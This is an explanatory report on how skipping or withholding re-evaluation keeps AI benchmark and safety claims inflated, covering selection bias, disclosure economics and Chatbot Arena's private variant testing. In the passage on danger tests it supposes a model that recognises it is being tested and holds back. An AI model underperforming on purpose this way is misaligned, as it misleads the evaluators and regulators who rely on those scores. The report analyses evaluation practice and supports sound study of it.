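# How avoiding re-evaluation preserves inflated claims about AI capability and safety

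## What an AI test result claims and what testing again means

AI developers test their models before release and publish many of the results. Customers use these results to compare products, and regulators increasingly treat some of them as evidence about how a model behaves. Re-evaluation means testing a model, or its changed successor, again after someone has published or relied on a result. A second test can show that the first result was lucky, or that it describes a version no longer on sale. A developer with a good result therefore has little to gain from testing again and something to lose. An inflated claim is one that presents a model as more capable or safer than further testing would show, and it can survive when nobody tests again.

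Most published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens them to standardized tests for machines. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to repair, or harmful requests the model should refuse. An answer key, a program or a second AI model (a "judge") marks each attempt, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks passed. Although the scores look settled, consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

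### A score, a rank and a safety finding

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. NIST's *New Report*, of February 2026, separates two claims that a developer could be making with that number. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the model gets question $i$ right. Benchmark accuracy is the average over the $n$ questions in the test,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i,$$

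while generalized accuracy is the average of $p$ over the whole population of similar questions from which those $n$ came. The best estimate may be 80% in both cases, but the second claim has to allow for the luck of which questions ended up in the test. By the simplest method, the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Here that comes to about 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs some 5.5 points either way. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. Readers nearly always want the generalized figure, since nobody buys a model to answer those 200 questions.

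A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. A model's rank is partly a claim about the other models, and it is less certain when the gaps between neighbouring models are small. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly redrew the prompts at random and rebuilt the ranking. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the redraws, the top two in only 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Such a ranking reliably identifies the worst model, but it is less reliable for identifying the best, which is what most people use it for.

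Safety findings are often judgements that a model stays below some threshold. These may be the main conclusions of a system card (some developers say "model card"), the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model does not cross the company's "CB-2" threshold, the level at which a model could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Test scores contributed to this conclusion but did not settle it. Opus 5 performed about as well on the automated tests as another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic relied on further evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger of the two. Anyone who wanted to repeat the finding would have to repeat that reasoning as well as the tests.

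Even a simple safety score needs an argument that it measures what people say it measures. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found that no single trait accounted for the models' responses. The total score therefore does not isolate one general tendency to refuse.

### Which object the result describes

One product name can refer to many versions of a model. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which may differ from the version they release. They may also train or tune several variants, and may test them privately, before choosing one to release. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshot of Opus 5 with safeguards included, unless it specifies otherwise. For one test of influence campaigns, it also used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6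 Astra System Card* (2026) that it tested responses to harmful requests without system-level safeguards, the protections that surround the model in the product. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who compares the two companies' figures might be comparing results for different kinds of systems.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a family identifier such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchanging version. Of the nine companies examined, only Anthropic named the exact snapshot behind its safety evaluation, and only in part. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety document.

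When an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools) is tested, the result depends on its harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that assembles the model's instructions, passes its commands to tools and controls when to retry or stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The 9.5-point gain from changing the harness is almost twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest scores of six leading models in the standardized harness.

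A test result also depends on settings and computing budget, including how long the model may work, how many attempts count and how much text it may produce. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's figures and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie suspects some mixture of differences in benchmark revision, harness, tools, budget and scoring, since a gap that large is unlikely to come from the model alone.

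A complete claim would therefore include the checkpoint, the harness, the settings, the questions and the date, but published claims almost never do. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to run the test again.

### Rerunning, replicating and testing a changed model

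The simplest form of re-evaluation is to rerun a test with the same model, questions and settings. This measures noise, which can be large. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged setup with 95 tasks, with scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8% and a mean of 69.4%. A developer that ran the test once and published 76.8% would be reporting honestly, but its score would be more than seven points above the mean. Part of the variation came from the AI judge, which wrote new marking criteria each time. Individual outcomes can also change while the total stays nearly the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged judge on the same answers shifted the overall score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

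Replication is a repeat of a test by different people, or with new questions, to see whether the finding holds. It can catch errors that a rerun would reproduce. The obvious one is contamination, where a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, so the model will pass the same test again. More generally, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while covering too little of the ability it is supposed to measure.

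Some tests are designed to use new or unseen questions. The organisers of a held-out test keep its questions from developers so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme of this kind. The organisers of a dynamic benchmark replace or add questions on a schedule.

Finding new people to test a model is harder than finding new questions. A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's tests. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of 49,865 pairings of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have used different setups, so these differences do not show that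 any of the scores was wrong.

Testing a changed model shows whether the old result still describes what people are using now. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result "a dated claim" and describes two ways it can go out of date. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model but keeps the model's name. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Facchini tested four models for bias in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini had used. The fourth had kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias.

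A lower score for a changed model does not prove that the original score was inflated. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that an old result is still evidence about the system tested, but that claims about accuracy, rank or refusals often no longer hold when a successor arrives. Scores can also change because the judge has changed. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated older mental-health benchmarks, with substitutes for retired models, and found that on one benchmark the newer AI judges gave lower marks to identical answers. *Claw-Eval* (2026) notes that when a company's product serves as the test harness, nobody can reproduce the old scores after the company updates it. A fair comparison over time has to use the same judge and harness, or test the old and new models together.

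### Five ways a favourable result goes unrepeated

The examples here are invented. They concern an imaginary company, Alder, and its assistant.

1. The developer changes the model and does not run the test again. Alder reports that its assistant refuses 98% of requests for help with fraud. In March it retunes the assistant to sound less stiff, and in June the sales page still shows 98%.

2. The developer runs the test again and keeps the result to itself, which makes it a withheld rerun. Alder has published 78% on a mathematics benchmark. Its engineers repeat the test before a conference, get 71%, and leave the old slide in place. This is one form of selective disclosure: publishing some test results and withholding others, so that readers see an unrepresentative sample.

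3. The developer withdraws or replaces the tested version. Alder enters a chatty variant on a leaderboard, comes first, releases a plainer variant under the same name and switches the first one off. Outsiders can test the product, but they cannot check the result.

4. Access or contract terms stop outsiders. A university group wants to repeat Alder's safety tests. Alder's terms of service forbid benchmarking, and the tests require a version without filters that only employees can reach.

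5. Nobody renews the test. Alder has used the same 300 exam questions since 2023. The questions and answers have since spread across the web, and each new model scores 97%. Alder does run the test every year, but it no longer finds out anything by doing so.

Only the withheld rerun requires someone at Alder to have seen a worse number. The other four can happen even if everyone there believes the published number.

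### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

For ordinary capabilities, an inflated claim is a score that is too high. This can result from luck, contamination, or choosing the highest-scoring variant. A refusal rate can be inflated in the same way, since the developer wants it to be high.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, a low score is the reassuring one. Testers might check, for example, whether the model can break into a computer network. But a failure shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions the testers gave it. A crude harness or too little computing power will lower the score without reducing the danger. So will evaluation awareness (a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested) if the model then holds back.

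Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI as saying that it counts such refusals as successes, so that the score is a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

A developer could thus make its model look both more capable and safer than it is by using an elaborate harness for its sales table and a bare one for its danger tests. Simply rerunning a danger test is a weak check on a low score, since the same crude setup will probably produce the same result. A useful retest would give the model better tools, more time and testers who try hard to make it succeed.

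### Avoidance, neglect and good reasons

"Avoidance" describes a pattern of missing tests, whether or not anyone decided to skip them. A planned launch gives a company a reason to fund the first round of testing, but the second may be neglected because it has no deadline, budget or owner and the team has moved on to the next model. Avoidance is deliberate only if somebody knew or suspected the result would be worse and for that reason chose not to test again or not to publish. Outsiders see the same gap in the record either way, so they need other evidence to claim it was intentional. Neglect and deliberate avoidance are easier to tell apart when there is a re-evaluation trigger, meaning a date, a change to the model or an event that obliges someone to test again. Companies also correct themselves. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, 19 days after publishing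 them, because it had misconfigured the test.

There are also good reasons not to retest, such as cost. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable as long as cheaper tests have established where the frontier is. Retesting also adds little when the checkpoint, safeguards and settings are unchanged and the first test included enough runs to measure the noise.

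A held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Every score the organiser returns gives the developer a hint about which version does better, and after enough hints the developer can tune towards questions it has never seen. A test can also become too easy to be informative. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Marie adds that quoting a competitor's public score can be fairer than rerunning the competitor's system in an unfamiliar setup, as long as the source is clear and the protocol is the same.

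Each of these reasons depends on a premise that somebody can check, such as whether the model stayed the same. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that developers who release often need not repeat every part of an evaluation, and that how much they retest should depend on the stakes, the scope of the claim and how opaque the change is. If a provider will neither freeze a version nor explain what it changed, the user has a narrower or conditional basis for relying on the old result.

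## Why a favourable result tends to be too favourable, and who gains from stopping there

A published score $X = \tau + \varepsilon$ combines the model's true (generalized) accuracy, $\tau$, with an error, $\varepsilon$, that comes from the particular set of questions and the particular run. For a model chosen in advance, the error averages zero. When people pick out a result because it is high, the error is positive on average, because high scores come disproportionately from tests where the model was lucky. That luck does not carry over to the next test, so the second score tends to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

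How far it falls depends on how much of the spread between scores is real. Suppose the true accuracies of comparable models are spread around an average $m$ with standard deviation $s$, the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, and both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the accuracy behind a score $x$ is then

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m).$$

With $m = 70\%$ and both standard deviations at 2 points, a model that scores 76% probably has a true accuracy near 73%, and should average about 73% on a second test with new questions. Likewise, a model that scored 64% should rise to about 67%. Even if nobody has done anything wrong, a developer can therefore expect a retest to raise a score below 70% and lower one above 70%.

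### The best of several private tries

The effect gets stronger when a developer tests several variants and publishes the highest score. Suppose there are $k$ variants, all equally good. Their errors are partly shared, because they all answer the same questions and an easy set lifts every score. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two variants, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The error of variant $v$ splits into a shared part and a part of its own:

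$$\varepsilon_v = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_v\right),$$

where $F$ and the $e_v$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking the top variant does nothing to $F$, which is the same for all of them and averages zero. It acts only on the $e_v$. The winner's score is therefore too high, on average, by

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_1,\dots,e_k)\right].$$

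The last factor is the expected value of the largest of $k$ standard normal draws. It depends only on $k$ and is 1.54 for ten draws. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula of the same form for choosing the best of any set of noisy options.

Take a benchmark of 500 questions and variants with a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500}$, or about 2 points. The best of ten variants will then show about 3.2 points too much if their errors are independent, and about 2.2 if they correlate at 0.5. The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives these surpluses, in percentage points:

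| Variants tested | Errors independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

A small search is enough to get a flattering score, since testing five variants produces about half the surplus of testing fifty. Scores from users' votes behave similarly. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 private variants raised the expected best score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by such votes, by about 50 points.

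The surplus depends heavily on the correlation, which is hard to estimate. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for five versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5, scored on the average of two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.46 if individual questions were redrawn, but 0.92 if whole subjects were redrawn from MMLU, the larger, exam-style benchmark. With the standard error held at 2 points, the surplus of the best of ten would be 2.3 points at the lower correlation and 0.9 at the higher one. Yang and Chen also calculate that 27 related variants raise the lead a developer must show over a rival by as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would, and they use this to ask how much hidden selection a published lead could survive.

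Variants usually differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true accuracies in the example also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are independent, the best of ten will score about 4.5 points above the family's average, and half of that lead will be ability. It therefore makes sense to release the top variant, but it is a mistake to quote the score that got it selected as a forecast of its future performance.

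The same thing happens when a developer searches over prompts or settings for a single model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish which setting happened to score best on the questions used in the search from how well a setting found by this kind of search would do, on average, on fresh questions. A buyer needs to know the second, which the winning score does not measure.

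Selection can inflate the top score even if every developer enters one model and tests it once. Economists call this the winner's curse, because in auctions the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 where the average winning bid was $10.01. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, tested for the same effect on 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top model's first score was off by 2.38 points on average, against 1.1 to 1.4 points for the models in second to fifth place. Halving a benchmark increases these errors by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, so the figures for full leaderboards are lower.

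On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the 79.2% shared by the two top models is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of those seven new leaders may well have been better than the models they displaced, but their margins were too small to establish that. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks.

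### What a fresh test does to the surplus

If the winning variant answers 500 new questions, the error in its new score is unrelated to the error that made it win. The new error averages zero, so the expected score is 70%, without the 3.2-point surplus. An outsider doesn't need to know how many variants the developer tried, or how alike they were, which makes a fresh test far more useful to them than any formula.

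A single fresh score is noisy too, and it can come out higher than the first. If the ten variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the new score is an eleventh draw from the same distribution, so a developer who retests has a one in eleven chance of getting an equal or better score. That chance rises to about one in five if the errors correlate at 0.5.

The retest has to use new questions, because rerunning the winner on the original 500 corrects for luck in the run but not for the chance that those questions happened to suit it. In tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring, the lowest of $k$ tries is too low by the same amount that the highest is too high in other tests.

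### How readers interpret silence

Suppose the developer has published a score of 73%, then privately run the fresh test and scored 70%. Whether it gains by not reporting the second score depends on what readers infer from its silence. Economists studied that question decades before language models were ranked, and their first answer was optimistic.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and cannot lie about it, but can be vague. A buyer who sees the label "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer should also conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the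 seller does best to state the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

By this argument, developers with the best rerun results would publish them to stand out. The best of the remaining developers would then publish theirs to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst result is unpublished and everyone can guess what it is.

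Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who holds $N$ pieces of data and can conceal any of them but falsify none. Milgrom notes that the conclusion depends on the buyer being able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." In a second version of the model, the buyer has time to take in only part of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece reported. A launch announcement with ten flattering benchmarks fits this model, and it does little harm to a reader who knows that the developer ran sixty. A reader who does not know how many were run cannot make the same inference. Milgrom mentions that case as a promising one to study but does not analyse it.

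Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the question of why managers withhold information that would affect only their company's share price. One answer is that investors are unsure whether the manager has any information. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of course notes from Duke University, works through the model. With probability $p$ the manager knows nothing and has to stay silent. Otherwise the manager sees a result $x$ and decides whether to publish it. Investors cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart, so they value silence at an average over both. The manager therefore publishes only results above some cut-off $y$, which solves

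$$p(\mu - y) = (1-p)\int_{x_{\min}}^{y} F(x)\,dx.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all possible results, $x_{\min}$ is the worst of them, and $F(x)$ is the probability that a result is $x$ or lower.

Suppose a rerun is equally likely to score anywhere between 60% and 80%, and readers think there is a one-in-four chance that nobody has rerun the test. Under this formula, the cut-off is 66.7%. A third of reruns fall below that, and developers hide them. Readers who see no rerun guess 66.7%, which is too low for developers that have no rerun, whose models would average 70%, and too high for those hiding one, whose reruns average 63.3%. Readers' scepticism lowers their guess, but not enough to make developers disclose the bad results.

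The more certain readers are that a rerun exists, the less a developer can hide. The cut-off is 68.3% if readers think there is a one-in-two chance that no rerun exists, and 61.8% if they think the chance is one in a hundred. Jiang infers from this that companies are more likely to disclose bad news as an earnings date approaches, because by then investors assume the company has its figures. A publicly known re-evaluation trigger should work the same way, since silence after the date would look much more like a bad result.

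### Stopping before there is anything to hide

A developer that never runs a second test has no bad result to hide. *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) models a party whose evidence becomes public as soon as it is gathered, and which can choose only when to stop gathering it. *Too much information?* (2008), a summary of the research, gives the example of a drug company that has to publish every study. Early trials show no short-term side effects, and the company decides not to run follow-up trials before releasing the drug.

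The scepticism that leads sellers to disclose in Grossman's model has no effect here. Readers know that the company stops when stopping suits it. But the company knows no more than they do about what the next trial would have found, so they can't infer anything about the drug from its decision to stop.

In *A Theory of Influence*, an earlier working paper on the same idea, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) derive the leader's best stopping rule. Their leader and decision-maker can stand for a developer and a regulator. Both believe with probability $p$ that a model is safe, and the regulator approves it once $p$ reaches $\alpha$. Evidence arrives in small, free pieces, and both update $p$ by Bayes' rule. The developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe. Below $\alpha$ it has no approval to lose, so it keeps testing, and it stops when $p$ reaches $\alpha$. If $p never gets that far,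 testing continues until both are almost certain that the model is unsafe.

A rational person cannot expect evidence to move their belief in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. The average of the possible final beliefs must therefore equal the starting belief, $p$. If $q$ is the probability of ending at $\alpha$ rather than near zero, then $p = q\alpha + (1-q)\times 0$, so the chance of approval is $q = p/\alpha$.

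Suppose the regulator initially believes a model has a 30% chance of being safe, and approves it only if that rises to at least 60%. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are safe. The developer wins approval for all 300 safe models and 200 unsafe ones, so 40% of the approved models are unsafe. If testing had always continued until the truth was clear, the regulator would have approved only the 300 safe ones.

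Suppose each approved developer is now offered one more test, which safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%. The probability of failing is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.34$. After a failure, the probability that the model is safe drops to $0.06/0.34$, or about 0.18, and the developer loses its approval. After a pass it rises to about 0.82, which gains the developer nothing, since 0.6 was already enough for approval. A developer that cares only about approval will therefore decline the test, even if it is free and the developer sincerely believes its model is probably safe. The same test looks quite good for the public, because among the 500 approved models it would catch 140 of the 200 unsafe ones and wrongly fail 30 of the 300 safe ones.

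The regulator's belief of 0.6 is accurate, since 60% of the models it approves are safe, and nobody in this example has misled anybody. The harm comes from treating "probably safe enough to approve" as "safe", and from leaving in place 140 approvals that one more test would have overturned. By contrast, a reader who takes the score of the best of ten variants at face value has a belief that is wrong on average.

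The result also depends on the threshold. Brocas and Carrillo point out that if the decision-maker's response rises in a straight line with the evidence, the party controlling the evidence gains nothing from that control. A developer whose sales were proportional to customers' confidence would expect the same sales with or without the retest. But many rewards in AI depend on a threshold, such as first place on a leaderboard, a customer's minimum score, or a danger level that a model must be found to fall below. A developer whose model has barely cleared one of these thresholds has the most to lose from another test.

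Economists built these models for sellers, managers and committees, so their use here is an analogy. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that existing work on monitoring and testing has much to offer AI evaluation, but that someone still has to apply it properly, and that AI may differ in ways that need separate study. In particular, real tests cost money, and developers often have a private hunch about what the next one will show. If a developer skips a test because of such a hunch, Dye's model applies again, and the developer's silence carries some information.

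### Objections to the argument

To discount impressive scores accurately, sceptical readers would need to know how many variants the developer tried and how similar they were. Yang and Chen note that neither is public. Deducting three points from every score would be about right for a developer that picked the best of ten unrelated variants, but unfair to one that tested a single model once. It would also give the second developer a reason to test ten variants next time.

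In the stopping example, the regulator has no exaggeration to discount, but it could require a belief of 0.8 that the system is safe. The chance of approval would then fall to 37.5%, and the unsafe share of approved systems to 20%. This requirement is hard to stick to, because a regulator that really thinks 0.6 is good enough will be tempted to approve when a developer stops at 0.7. Developers will stop early if they expect the regulator to give in.

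A more serious objection is that rivals and customers can retest. Brocas and Carrillo extend their model to a decision-maker who can pay to learn the truth, and find that the developer then has to supply more evidence. In the approval example, suppose a full check costs one-fifth of the harm from approving an unsafe model. The regulator would check before approving any model with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. The developer does best to keep testing until the regulator believes the model is 80% likely to be safe and will approve it without checking. The power to retest therefore improves the outcome even though the regulator never uses it. Competition between sources of evidence also weakens the effect and can sometimes remove it, according to a news release from the University of Southern California.

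This protection is only as strong as the threat that someone else will check the result. A single customer pays the full cost of a check but avoids only its own small share of the harm, so it will usually rely on the published number. Rivals have more reason to check, but they want a low score and can stop testing as soon as they find one. Reuel and colleagues found that second evaluations are rare.

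Concern for its reputation might give a developer a reason to retest even when retesting by outsiders does not. Grossman deliberately leaves reputation out, assuming no long-term relationship with buyers so as to make the strongest case for concealment, but AI developers sell to the same customers year after year. In the approval example, the extra test lowers the chance of having an unsafe model on the market from 40% to 12%, but carries a 34% chance of losing the approval. The test is worth running only if the expected damage from keeping an unsafe model on the market is more than about 1.2 times the value of the approval ($0.34/0.28$). If there is a one in ten chance that anyone finds out, the scandal has to do damage worth about twelve times the approval. A failure that injures people might do that much damage, but a benchmark score three points too high on a model that the developer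 will replace within months almost certainly will not. Exposure also usually requires somebody else to test again, so reputation depends on outside testing more than it replaces it.

Developers often want to retest when the first result was bad. This makes the individual result more accurate by correcting for unlucky runs and broken setups. In the approval example, if developers whose models failed the extra test could keep testing, all 30 of the safe models would eventually regain approval, along with 20 of the 140 unsafe ones.

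But retesting only bad results biases the published scores, even if the developer hides nothing at the end. Suppose a developer tests a model whose true accuracy is 70%, runs a fresh test whenever the first score is below 70%, and then publishes the second score whatever it is. The developer keeps high first scores and replaces low ones, so the published score averages about 70.8%. The average would be 70% if the developer had decided which models to test twice before seeing any scores, and had published the second score each time.

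## What leaderboard records show about private testing and withdrawn scores

Developers rarely publish how many variants they tested before choosing one, so the best evidence about private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that outsiders could watch. It started at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now named Arena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Arena has since collected more than 82 million votes.

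### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote and, according to Contrary Research, ignores any votes cast after the names appear.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses a Bradley–Terry model, a method that also ranks athletes and video-game players. It gives each model $i$ a score $A_i$ such that

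$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(A_i-A_j)/400}},$$

and picks the scores that best fit all the votes. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time, and a 17-point lead about 52%. The method can even compare two models that have never met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Scores get more precise as votes accumulate. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The method assumes that each score comes from an ordinary sample of votes, which is not true if a developer collects several scores and keeps the highest.

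### The private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh of the AI company Cohere and colleagues at several universities and institutes, is the main investigation of this practice. It draws on records of about 2 million comparisons and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so private testing could not be detected from those records. To detect it, the researchers ran a script from January to March 2025 that entered 5,864 comparisons on the site and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves.

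The researchers traced 64 private models to ten organisations and could not trace another 14. Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for models that read images. They found none from academic labs.

Asking a model who made it does not reliably identify it. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. But Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its point-by-point reply. Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes on the leaderboard and its researchers began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models to users less often than competing models. They disclose this in the paper.

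Arena gave each developer the private scores for its models and published only the score of the model the developer released. The unpublished scores are therefore from first tests of related models, not repeat tests of the released one, but publishing only one score is still selective disclosure.

Singh and colleagues wrote that an "unstated policy" gave this opportunity to a few preferred companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. The practice was not secret, but the written policy had apparently left out this most important point. The researchers learned of the practice in conversations with Arena that began in November 2024.

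Arena said it did not favour large companies, noting that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Cohere had never tested privately before and submitted at least four of its variants for the study. Arena also argued, more convincingly, that large labs submit more models because they build more.

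### How much of the gain is luck

A chosen variant's lead reflects both luck and real quality. Arena and its critics disagree mainly about how to separate the two.

Singh and colleagues tried both cases on the live site in March 2025. They submitted two copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

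Arena objected, correctly, that the confidence intervals for the two copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. The intervals run about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models measured that precisely will differ by 12 points on average. But the researchers need to show only that noise exists and that the developer can keep the higher number. A developer that picked the higher-scoring of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one to the other.

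Arena also criticized the paper's simulation. In an earlier version, testing 20 private variants raised a score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, objects that this version drew scores from bell curves instead of simulating votes, and that the result depended entirely on how wide the researchers had made the curves. The criticism was sound, and the revised paper simulates votes and gets the lower figure of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summary boxes still gives about 100 points for ten variants. The revised figure also depends on how much the variants differ, which nobody outside the companies knows.

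Arena simulated 50 tests of identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, and the best score was about 11 points too high. An appendix to the revised paper calculates 17.7 points for the same case, but its approximation overestimates the effect. The exact factor for the best of 50 independent draws gives about 14. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on how much luck alone raises the best score.

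The larger figures come mostly from real differences between variants. If a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (the appendix's illustrative value), the top variant will score about 42 points above the family's average. About 38 of those points reflect a real lead among Arena's voters, and only about 4 are luck. If the variants are identical, the top one will score only about 13 points above the average, all of it due to luck.

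This supports Arena's position that any large gain has to come from a better model. The selection bias that Singh and colleagues say "does not vanish" with more votes is the real difference between the chosen variant and the others, not an error in the published score. Their complaint about fairness is stronger. In another of their simulations, a family of models that is weaker on average outranks a stronger family because the weaker family's developer tested several variants and the rival submitted only one. The ranking may be right about the two released models and still mislead anyone who uses it to judge which company builds better models.

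### How quickly new votes remove the luck

Arena's strongest argument is that it keeps testing models after release. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a released model faces something close to a fresh test, and "selection bias quickly goes to zero". Few static benchmarks have anything similar.

How quickly the surplus disappears depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from before release. If it pools them with the new ones, a model chosen on 3,000 private votes with an 11-point surplus would still be 6.6 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and the surplus would fall below one point only after about 30,000. If Arena discarded the private votes at release, the surplus would disappear at once, though the score would be noisier at first. When Arena wrote its reply, it listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The launch-day score, which is the one a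 company quotes in its announcement, could therefore consist entirely of the votes used to select the variant.

A model also has to stay in circulation to keep being tested. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer comparisons in the records from 3 March to 23 April 2025, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They call the 205 "silently deprecated", but that count seems too high, because 205 and 47 add up to more than 243 and so some models must be in both groups. The paper's breakdown by type of licence implies that Arena had retired roughly 170 without listing them. Even so, most of the models on the board were no longer getting the new votes that Arena's argument relies on, so any luck left in their scores remained.

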